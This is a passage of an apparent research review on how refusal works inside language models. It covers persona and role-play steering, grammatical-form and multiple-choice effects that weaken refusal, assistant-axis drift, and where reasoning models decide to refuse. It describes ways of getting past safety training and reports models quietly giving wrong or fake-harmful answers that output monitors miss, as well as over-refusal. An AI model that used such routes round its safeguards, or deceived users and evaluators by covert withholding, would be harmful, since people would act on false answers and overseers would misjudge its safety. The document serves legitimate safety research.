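| Same, persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Same, persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
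| Same, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Same, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude from these results that the steered model still computes a refusal, but that the persona blocks its expression in a band of late layers.

The most striking recovery, at layer 20, is weak evidence for this, because there the removal directly follows the addition:

(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·v̂)v̂ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

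Removing the component along v at layer 20 also removes the added steering vector, whatever its strength α, so the vector never reaches later layers. The 96.8% result therefore shows only that Llama can refuse without its ordinary component along v. Removal at layer 18 fails because it comes before the steering, which then takes full effect. The difference between layers 18 and 20 reflects the order of the two interventions, so it isn't evidence of a boundary inside the model.

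By layer 22, two further layers have processed the steered activations, but removing the component along the persona direction v still restores most refusals. Most of the persona's influence must therefore still lie along v. By layer 24, the same removal restores only about half of Llama's refusals and few of Qwen's, because much of the influence has spread into other directions. Removing a random direction restores no refusals, so the recovery is specific to v.

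This supports the claim that layers after 22 respond to the persona component and suppress refusal, but it doesn't show that personas generally act late. A vector added at layer 20 can affect only later layers, whereas a persona in the prompt can influence the computation from the first layers. Adding the same kind of vector at layer 10 might have produced an earlier band.

#### Where the judges disagree

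Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal in Llama by adding the refusal direction at different layers. Adding it at layer 14 left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%. They take this to mean that the suppression happens after the model has computed the refusal signal.

But the judges' results for the replies in the early condition differ sharply. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked 98.1% of them as unsafe. StrongREJECT gave them an average score of 0.008 out of 1, and a third judge, which measured leaked harmful information, gave them 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. A reply counted as a harmful answer if either Llama Guard or StrongREJECT flagged it, so the 95.8% rate depends almost entirely on Llama Guard. If the other two scores are accurate, these replies contained almost nothing harmful, and some may have been broken text.

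Another condition suggests that adding refusal early was itself the problem. When Zhong and Li removed the persona at layer 22 and also added refusal at layer 14, Llama refused 31.9% of requests, compared with 85.9% without the addition. Blocked expression can't explain why adding refusal made the model refuse less. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may introduce a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the removal experiments.

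The large share of replies labeled degenerate under persona steering, 56% in Llama, is also hard to interpret. A reply gets this label if it contains no stock refusal phrase and neither safety judge flags it. All 50 answers to harmless questions stayed coherent under the same steering, and 26% of Qwen's replies to harmful requests counted as degenerate even without steering. Some of the replies labeled degenerate may therefore be vague or safe answers rather than incoherent text.

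#### Is it a persona?

The supposed persona vector may have little to do with character. Zhong and Li computed it by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to withhold information or refuse, so it includes the difference between complying and refusing.

Zhong and Li respond that the vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. This rules out simple cancellation, but as with the cones of refusal directions, right angles alone don't establish a separate mechanism. Their evidence better supports the more cautious claim in their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, that personas "can condition refusal".

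The angle between the persona and refusal directions also depends on how researchers define a persona. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a cosine of +0.65 between the refusal direction and a role-play direction in the same Llama model, and +0.74 in Mistral-7B. Amplifying refusal while suppressing the role-play direction reduced the success rate of role-play attacks on Mistral from 86% to 51%.

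### What role-play does to the signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied roles that come from the prompt in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. Role-play framing sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests in all four open models they tested. To find out what had changed inside the models, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They measured the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, first at the request and again at the formatting tokens that open the model's reply. They then calculated what share of the difference in plain prompts remained in role-play, using the ratio that Oppong and colleagues used to compare languages.

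In the late layers of three models, when role-play stopped a model from refusing a request, 75–80% of the harm signal remained at the request, but only 9–14% remained at the start of the reply, near the point of decision. When the model still refused in role-play, 26–30% remained at the start of the reply.

The last comparison shows that most of the signal disappears even when the model still refuses. Under role-play, the share falls from 1 to about 0.28 when the model still refuses and to about 0.12 when it doesn't. Some of the groups behind these averages were very small. For two of the four role-play framings, Llama still refused only four or five requests.

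Part of the decline may come from the order of the text. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so role-play instructions that follow the request can't affect how the model processes the request tokens. The opening tokens of the reply draw on the whole prompt, of which the request is only a small part. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore describe the decline as a pattern across positions rather than an identified mechanism.

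They also tested whether the weakened signal affects refusal by adding the missing difference back at the start of the reply. This restored refusal, in some settings for every request that had lost it. But they had computed the correction from those same requests, so it would probably work less often on new ones. In a related test on separate requests, edits that countered the effect of a fictional scenario also increased refusal of harmless role-play requests, by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The edits pushed the models towards refusing without restoring their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

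In Llama-3.1-8B, role-play seems to affect refusal in layers well before the late band that Zhong and Li describe. Chowdhury and colleagues copied the output of three attention heads in layer 15 from a run without the scenario into the role-play run. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points, and random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Replacing the output of an MLP block in layer 10 countered the effect of the accompanying task instructions, reducing harmful answers by 33 points. Most of the test requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project, so these figures need confirmation on new requests. The character description also contributed less than the rest of the framing, so the results are better evidence about role-play as a whole than about identity.

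### Drift from the default assistant

A model can leave its usual persona without anyone assigning it a new one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three large open models move from the assistant character that they play by default. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. The assistant axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

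a = mean(h | default assistant) − mean(h | fully playing another role)

In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though the simulated users weren't trying to get around safety training. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The apparently gradual drift may therefore be mostly a response to each new message.

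*ContextEcho* (2026) found that long coding sessions can cause drift too. The size of the drift varied widely among the 23 models tested, which came from ten organisations. The drift mainly affected how the models spoke and described themselves, and a single reminder largely restored the assistant's manner of speaking.

Drift is moderately correlated with harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues had Qwen3 32B adopt a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further its first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer (correlations of 0.39–0.52). The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant end.

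Steering towards the assistant made all three models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that assigned them a harmful character. They usually did this without refusing, by redirecting the question towards something harmless, such as a legal boycott instead of sabotage. The assistant axis seems to control what kind of answer the model gives more than whether it refuses. This is consistent with Zhong and Li's finding that the refusal direction is nearly at right angles to the axis.

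#### Keeping a model near its default

To stabilise the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the projection onto the axis, where â is the axis scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − min(h·â − τ, 0) â

If τ is 5, this raises a projection of 3 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Unlike constant steering, the method, called activation capping, therefore has no effect while the projection stays in its normal range. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it cut harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same measures, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

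A limit calibrated in English doesn't carry over to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3 32B. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 in Spanish to 0.38 in Swahili. Two Swahili runs agreed at 0.89, so sampling noise explains little of this variation. English was the only language in which the model's ordinary replies lay above the English threshold, so capping at that threshold would alter normal behaviour in all the others, most of all in low-resource languages.

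Yoo and colleagues suggest that models are easier to push into harmful roles in low-resource languages because their default state in those languages is already closer to role-play. The steering results give this limited support. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis led to a rate of harmful answers only 2.1 percentage points higher than steering along the English axis. The steering tests also used machine translations that no human had checked.

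#### Personas and a harmless task

A persona can also reduce refusal when there is little harm to recognise. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of arbitrary groups, as in a classic psychology experiment on favouritism. In one version, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with an agreeable persona and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. Both personas also lowered refusal in the other three versions.

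Opposite characters had the same effect, so agreeableness can't be the explanation. Any assigned identity might weaken the default assistant's caution, or it might signal that the task is a simulation. Bose didn't test a persona without character traits, such as a bare name, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities. Stating that the task was a psychology study lowered refusal when the groups were explicitly fictional and raised it when they sounded real, which suggests that refusal depends at least partly on how the model interprets the task.

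### A changed reading or a blocked refusal?

The evidence favours the view that user personas change the model's harm signal, while adopted personas weaken refusal but leave that signal in place. This is plausible because information about the user bears on what a request is for, which can change how harmful it seems, whereas a role bears on how the model should reply.

However, the methods may exaggerate this contrast. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked the model about motives, which could only reveal a change in interpretation. Zhong and Li intervened at layer 20, after the model had done much of its processing of the request, so their experiment was unlikely to detect such a change. The role-play study is the best designed to compare the two explanations, because it measures the harm signal both at the request and at the start of the reply. Its results favour blocked expression, but the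 signal at the request also fell by 20–25%. If the model refuses only when the signal exceeds a threshold, a drop of that size could change whether it refuses borderline requests.

Restoring the refusal signal at the start of the reply doesn't show where the persona acts, because a strong enough refusal signal makes a model refuse harmless requests too. A better test would restore only the harm signal, at the request, and leave the persona's other effects in place. If the model then refused harmful requests but not their harmless counterparts, the persona must have changed how the model judged the requests' harmfulness. If the model still answered harmful requests with the harm signal back at full strength, the persona would be blocking refusal at a later step. Running this test on user personas and adopted personas in the same model would show whether the two kinds work differently.

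## Why do grammar and answer format change the outcome?

A user can rewrite a harmful command as a question or a statement, or add a list of answers to choose from. These changes require no persona or other language, and the information requested stays almost the same. Many models nevertheless treat the versions differently, although the global hypothesis predicts that they will treat them alike.

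### A feature for the imperative

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 chat models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless lookalikes. The requests were all in the imperative, the form used for commands, and a language model rewrote each one in seven other grammatical forms. The share of harmful requests that a model answered at least once in ten attempts was 15 to 71 percentage points higher in its worst form, the one in which it answered the most, than in the imperative.

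Counting the worst of ten attempts magnifies the effect. A model that answers a request 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of answering it at least once in ten attempts. In Gemma-2 2B, the gap between the imperative and the worst form was 60 points over ten attempts, but 24 points when the model always chose the most likely next token.

Klerings and colleagues tested whether the models still recognised the harm by building a probe from imperative requests and applying it to all eight forms. Its accuracy was around 70% in each, so they conclude that recognition is intact and that something else weakens the refusal. The lookalikes make this a hard test, but a probe with a 30% error rate could easily miss a moderate drop in the harm signal.

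They searched for the other influence in Gemma-2 2B, using sparse autoencoders to split the activations in early layers into features. For each feature they estimated

effect on refusal = d · ∇R

where d is the feature's direction and ∇R is the gradient of R, the later projection onto the refusal direction. From the features with the largest effects, they kept those that were more active on imperatives than on another grammatical form in unrelated text. The feature they studied most closely has an automatically generated label that describes imperative verbs and commands.

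Gemma had answered 97 of the 700 harmful requests phrased in non-imperative forms. When Klerings and colleagues strengthened the imperative feature, Gemma refused all 97. Strengthening random features produced refusals for only 18% of them. Weakening the imperative feature had a much smaller effect, suppressing refusal for 23% of the 100 harmful imperatives, all of which Gemma had refused. Most of the resulting replies were harmless, and only 8% of the requests received a harmful answer. Strengthening similar features in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals, but weakening them undid only 23% and 3% of refusals.

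The 100% figure shows that the feature can cause refusal, but it doesn't measure how much the feature normally contributes. The researchers selected the feature for its effect on the refusal signal, and they chose a steering strength that pushed this signal above its average for refused requests.

It's also uncertain whether the feature represents grammar. Six other features turned more than 90% of the answers into refusals, and several of their labels mention instructions or "how to" phrases. Gemma may be responding to a request for instructions, which is usually clearer in an imperative than in a question. If so, some of the rewritten requests also differ slightly in meaning.

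### The soft AND-gate

Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a soft version of an AND-gate, a switch that turns on only when both of its inputs are on. Here the inputs are harmful content and imperative form. Strengthening the imperative feature made Gemma refuse every harmful request it had previously answered, but only 49–66% of the harmless lookalikes, depending on their form. Imperative form alone doesn't seem to cause refusal, since three larger models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday requests in the imperative. That test didn't strengthen the imperative feature, so it doesn't show whether doing so would make a model refuse everyday requests too.

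A toy model that adds the two signals and refuses when the total exceeds 3 behaves in much the same way.

| Request | Harm signal | Imperative signal | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, imperative | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Refused |
| Harmful, another form | 2 | 0 | 2 | Answered |
| Everyday, imperative | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Answered |
| Extremely harmful, another form | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | Refused |

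A harm signal of 2 or an imperative signal of 1.5 is not enough on its own to cross the threshold. Steering that adds 1.5 to the imperative signal raises the second request's total from 2 to 3.5, and the model refuses it. The same steering raises a harmless lookalike with a harm signal of 1 to only 2.5, but a lookalike with a harm signal of 1.8 reaches 3.3, and the model refuses it by mistake.

The gate is soft because a strong enough harm signal can compensate for a missing imperative, as in the last row. With a strict gate, Gemma would have answered every harmful request that wasn't phrased as an imperative, but it refused 603 of the 700. Klerings and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal".

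Adding the signals also explains part of Gemma's over-refusal. It refused 25% of the harmless lookalikes when they were phrased as imperatives, but only 8–17% in six of the other seven forms. Klerings and colleagues attribute this dependence on form to post-training data in which most requests are imperatives.

### When the answer has to be a letter

Many safety tests use multiple-choice questions because a program can easily score a letter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, measured safety was 4.8 percentage points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These gaps partly reflect differences in scoring, since a program extracted the letters while a language model judged the open-ended answers.

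The format can also change without the evaluator noticing. Gringras tested a system that splits each task among several copies of a model. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so most copies received an open-ended question.

Demanding an answer also appears to reduce over-refusal. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several models were more likely to wrongly refuse to rate how offensive a text was when the prompt let them respond freely. With that kind of prompt, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time. Prompt wording made little difference on a logical inference task, so the effect depends on the subject as well as the format.

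Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also created an open-ended version of each question by removing the options.

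Llama refused in about 10% of its replies to open-ended questions, and Qwen in about 1%. When the questions came with answer options and an instruction to reply with a letter, both models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They also chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the rest, so they weren't giving wrong answers in place of refusals.

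#### How the refusal signal weakens

Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens to find the layers at which the models selected a letter. A tuned lens is a small trained map that estimates what the model will write from each layer's activations. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of a typical first word of a refusal stayed near zero. On open-ended questions, the probability of the refusal word rose gradually from layer 11.

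The contrast may come partly from the method, which used a separately trained lens for each format. A lens trained on prompts that nearly always end in a letter may learn to predict letters and miss a faint refusal signal.

The refusal direction gives a more direct measure. The table shows the cosine between this direction and Llama's activations at layer 11.

| Questions | Cosine with the refusal direction |
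|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |

The signal was about three times weaker in the multiple-choice version, close to its level on harmless prompts. The difference had the same sign in Qwen, but both values were near zero and the samples were small.

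Epifantsev and colleagues then tested whether choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. In Llama, they silenced the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Silencing random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, the probability of the refusal word did not recover.

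The Llama result is not direct evidence that letter selection suppresses refusal, although they interpret it that way. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making the letters less likely makes the other tokens more likely even if the refusal signal stays the same. The silenced heads also lie in roughly layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the weak signal at layer 11.

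The instruction to answer with a letter is a more likely cause. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the refusal word had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding the instruction lowered this to about 0.05, while only describing the task as multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Three versions of the instruction had similar effects, whether they came from the developer or the user.

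Answering a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject may sometimes be reasonable, because the options already contain the correct answer and choosing a letter reveals less than a written explanation would. A WMDP score measures what a model knows about such a subject, not whether it would refuse to explain it.

### Withholding the answer instead

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, 129 questions with two options each. The model answered all of them correctly, but when the researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct answers), about what guessing would produce. The average doesn't show whether the model was effectively guessing or reliably got particular questions wrong.

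The model still represented the right answer. In 93% of cases, a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, though the feature was weaker than before. To explain why the model often chose the wrong letter, Goel and colleagues looked at how attention heads select an option.

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to break the resulting attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

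contribution = query feature × key feature × w

The weight w depends on the head and is positive for some feature pairs and negative for others. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a query feature signals that an answer is needed, and a key feature marks the correct option. Together they raise that option's attention score, and the head carries the option's letter forward.

A harmful purpose activates another pair of query and key features. Goel and colleagues call the query feature "refuse and redirect" because it is usually active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. The key features respond to harmful phrases. The pair lowers the attention score only when the refusal feature and a harmful-phrase feature are both active.

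Suppose the head normally gives the correct option a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. With a harmful purpose, the harm and refusal features subtract 2.5 from the correct option, which contains the dangerous information, and 0.3 from the wrong one. The scores become 0.5 and 0.7, so the head attends slightly more to the wrong option. The information about which answer is correct is still present, but the head no longer passes it on reliably.

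Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. In the example, this removes both subtractions and returns the scores to 3 and 1. Goel and colleagues also strengthened the harm feature on the wrong option, which raised accuracy to 81%, presumably because it lowered that option's attention score too. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option would help in the example, but it did not reliably help in practice. They suggest that harm recognition may be spread over more features and layers than the refusal feature.

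Goel and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the mechanism may not apply to other models. The essay *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question. Yet some Llama 3 models answered accurately when the options came first, using nearly the same attention heads as when the question came first. So these heads may rely on something other than a correct-answer feature, at least in Llama.

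Requiring a letter as the answer had different effects in the two studies. In Llama, it weakened the refusal signal without changing accuracy. In Haiku, the refusal feature was active but affected which letter the model chose. The studies used different models, and their prompts also differed, since the WMDP questions state no harmful purpose.

### What a count of refusals misses

When a model refuses openly, users know it is withholding something, so they can object, explain themselves or look elsewhere. If it misjudges an innocent user and gives a wrong letter instead of refusing, that user has a false answer and no reason to doubt it.

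Evaluators who counted only refusals would record all 129 of Haiku's answers as compliance, although about half gave the user the wrong option. Evaluators testing for dangerous knowledge would wrongly conclude that the model didn't know the answers.

The same problem occurs in longer replies. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some advanced models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is harmless because of subtle errors. Every output-based monitor tested failed to recognize these replies as fake, while probes on the models' activations detected them reliably. The Haiku result shows that interference in a few attention heads can cause withholding without a plan to deceive.

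Models can also withhold information openly. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a model to give general information while leaving out dangerous details, and to explain when it can't help. The training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a reply that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. A helpful partial answer can get a high reward, but it would be recorded as compliance in a count of refusals.

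| Reply to a harmful request | Is the withholding visible to the user? | In a count of refusals | To a judge that can't check the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Yes | Refusal | Safe |
| Partial answer that states its limits | Yes | Compliance | Usually safe |
| Wrong answer presented as correct | No | Compliance | May look harmful |
| Correct harmful answer | Nothing withheld | Compliance | Harmful |

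Phrase matching also introduces errors. Gringras found that it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. To detect hidden withholding, researchers need to ask questions with known answers, both with and without a harmful purpose, as in the Haiku study.

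## When a model reasons first, where is the decision to refuse made?

Most of the chat models in the experiments so far start their reply as soon as they have processed the prompt. The first few words usually show whether the reply is a refusal, so the model has to decide at the boundary between prompt and reply. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of tokens long, and then bases its answer on both the prompt and the chain. It could therefore decide at the end of the prompt, somewhere in the chain, or at the boundary between the chain and the answer.

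A model can also write different chains of thought for the same prompt, because it normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Each chain is a different route to an answer, so the model could refuse a request on one run and comply with the same request on another.

### How much depends on the chain

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open reasoning models. Two are small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger DeepSeek-R1 by training them to imitate about 800,000 samples of the larger model's output. The third, Qwen3-8B, also learned to reason by distillation. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning instead, and taught it to reason about written safety policies before it answers.

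If a model has already decided by the end of the prompt, it shouldn't matter which chain it happens to write. To test this, Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For this experiment they added another 500 borderline prompts, because some models, GPT-OSS-20B in particular, refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and then five answers per chain. The researchers scored all 25 answers with the StrongREJECT rubric, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, and compared two standard deviations (σ):

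spread for the prompt = σ(all 25 scores)

spread within chains = average over the five chains of σ(the five scores from that chain)

Suppose a prompt has only two chains. Every answer that follows the first chain scores 0, and every answer that follows the second scores 1. The average is 0.5 and each score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation for the prompt is 0.5. Within each chain the scores are identical, so the standard deviation there is 0, and the choice of chain explains all of the variation. If each chain instead led to a refusal half the time, both standard deviations would be 0.5 and the choice of chain would explain none of it.

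| Model | Average score | Spread for the prompt | Spread within chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain reduced the spread in all four models. Almost no spread remained in GPT-OSS-20B, but there was little to begin with. A spread of 0.045 would result if the model refused half the time on 9% of the prompts and gave the same decision every time on each of the others.

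Part of the reduction in spread within chains would occur even if the chains had no influence. Suppose a model gives five answers from each of five chains, refusing 24 times and complying once by chance. The spread across all 25 answers is 0.20. The chain with the compliant answer has a spread of 0.4 and the other four have a spread of zero, so the average within chains is 0.08, less than half the spread for the prompt. The drop of roughly 40–50% in the three distilled models is therefore weaker evidence of the chains' influence than it looks.

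Individual prompts give better evidence. For one prompt, the distilled Llama model's five chains had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 over ten answers each, and every answer from a given chain got the same score. GPT-OSS-20B had prompts like this too. For these prompts, the chain settles the outcome, and an evaluator who ran one only once would judge the model safe or unsafe depending on which chain it happened to produce. Prompts with a consistent outcome are harder to interpret because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could decide during the chain and still reach the same conclusion every time.

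### The opening sentence

To find out where in the reasoning chain the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. From each cut, they had the model write the rest of the chain and an answer ten times. The outcomes should be mixed after early cuts and become consistent after later ones, and the cut at which they become consistent shows where the decision is made.

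In the distilled Llama model, the variation fell sharply near the start of the chain, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually over the whole chain. The researchers then gave the distilled model different opening sentences for the same request and sampled 15 continuations of each. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For one request, the average score was 0.00 after one opening and 0.98 after another.

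These results come from prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected because their outcome depended on the chain. They kept only prompts with a spread of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within chains, and sampled 32 of these for each model. The results show how a decision forms when the chain determines the outcome, but not that an opening sentence usually decides whether a model refuses. Even for these prompts, the opening sentence didn't always decide the outcome. Six of the 28 opening sentences for which the paper gives results left the average score between 0.2 and 0.8.

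The same opening sentences had similar effects on the distilled Qwen model. In 23 of the 28 cases, the two models' average scores fell on the same side of 0.5. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the associations from DeepSeek-R1 through distillation, but they didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

Distillation may also explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B. A model trained to copy finished chains of thought may learn to write what looks like deliberation without using it to decide, while reinforcement learning rewards chains according to the answers they lead to. But the comparison involves one model of each kind, and GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and had explicit safety training. It also judged all the answers, including its own.

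### Has the model decided before it starts?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that reasoning contributes much less than it appears to. They trained a probe on the final-layer activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95 in Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The first word alone predicted the outcome barely better than chance, so the information was in the activations, not the visible text. Most of this information appeared in the last few positions of the prompt.

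They also measured how far the first part of a chain fixes the outcome. They cut chains off at various points, sampled eight final answers from each cut, and calculated

variation = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The result is 1 for an even split and 0 if all eight answers agree. After only 20% of the chain, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a chain that leads to refusal 95% of the time has a value of 0.19.

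Ri and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues. Ri and colleagues' probe compares different prompts. A model refuses some prompts almost every time and answers others almost every time, so a probe that separates these two kinds will do well even if the chain settles every close case. The probe's accuracy was 76–88% with refusals and answers weighted equally, which leaves room for such cases. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found the gradual decline in GPT-OSS-20B on prompts they had selected because the chain was decisive, while Ri and colleagues averaged over prompts not selected in this way.

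The signal at the end of the prompt isn't necessarily a decision. In a small test of a medical model, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found signs of concern while the model read 11 of the 14 harmful requests it later refused, all six harmful requests it answered, and none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an explicit refusal appeared mainly once it began to write. This concern resembles harm recognition, which a model can have without refusing, whereas Ri and colleagues trained their probe on the outcome itself.

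Ri and colleagues' most direct evidence against deliberation comes from reasoning chains that switch between refusal and compliance. Three language models labelled each sentence of a chain as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, and between 15% and 34% of chains switched at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. In 71–92% of cases the switch made no statistically significant difference to the answers, and about three-quarters of switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. A chain can therefore read like a debate when the outcome is already settled. The switches that did make a significant difference nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

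### The refusal cliff

A model that leans towards refusal in its chain of thought may still comply in its answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for where this happens. They trained a probe on last-layer activations from 256 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and ordinary helpful replies. The probe classified more than 95% of new examples correctly. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the chain of thought, and called its output the refusal score.

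In reasoning models that often gave harmful answers, including the two distilled DeepSeek models, the score rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed formatting tokens that close the chain. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff, and it was larger in deeper layers. Models that refused reliably had little or no cliff, and in some of them the score rose at the end.

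To explain the drop, they looked at what each attention head adds to the residual stream at that point:

contribution of a head = w·Δh + b

Here Δh is the head's output alone, and w and b come from the probe. This is a form of attribution that measures each head's effect on the probe's score instead of on refusal words. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the score. Silencing 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%. This is good evidence that the heads affect the answer, although Yin and colleagues warn that silencing many heads can produce broken text, which a safety classifier may count as safe.

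It's less certain that the model intended to refuse until the last moment. The probe's examples of refusals all concerned harmful requests, and its examples of ordinary replies all came from everyday conversations, so it may partly detect a harmful subject. A chain about a crime would then score high throughout, even if the model was going to comply. Ri and colleagues' results make this more plausible. In their models, the activations that led to refusal and those that led to compliance were far apart at the start of the chain, much closer in the middle, and far apart again at the end. If the same is true of the distilled models, a high score in the middle is weak evidence of what the answer will be. The cliff may be where the probe stops responding to the chain's subject and starts responding to the coming reply.

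#### A repair based on the cliff

Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose training data. For each of about 40,000 safety examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning chain, then kept the 700 examples with the largest drop. The table shows the share of harmful answers after training on different selections. JailbreakBench contains direct requests, and WildJailbreak contains disguised ones.

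| Training examples | JailbreakBench, distilled Llama | JailbreakBench, distilled Qwen | WildJailbreak, distilled Llama | WildJailbreak, distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 with the largest cliff | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| All of them | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the 700 examples produced most of the safety improvement of the full set and reduced general ability slightly less. But the comparison includes no random selection of 700, so it doesn't show that using the cliff to choose examples finds especially useful ones. Any small set of safety examples might do nearly as well. The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal.

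#### A drop at the other end of the chain

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared each of the same two distilled models with an ordinary chat model from the same family. They projected both models' activations onto refusal directions from the chat model. The two models were partly aligned while they processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, where the distilled model's chain begins, its projection fell while the chat model's stayed high.

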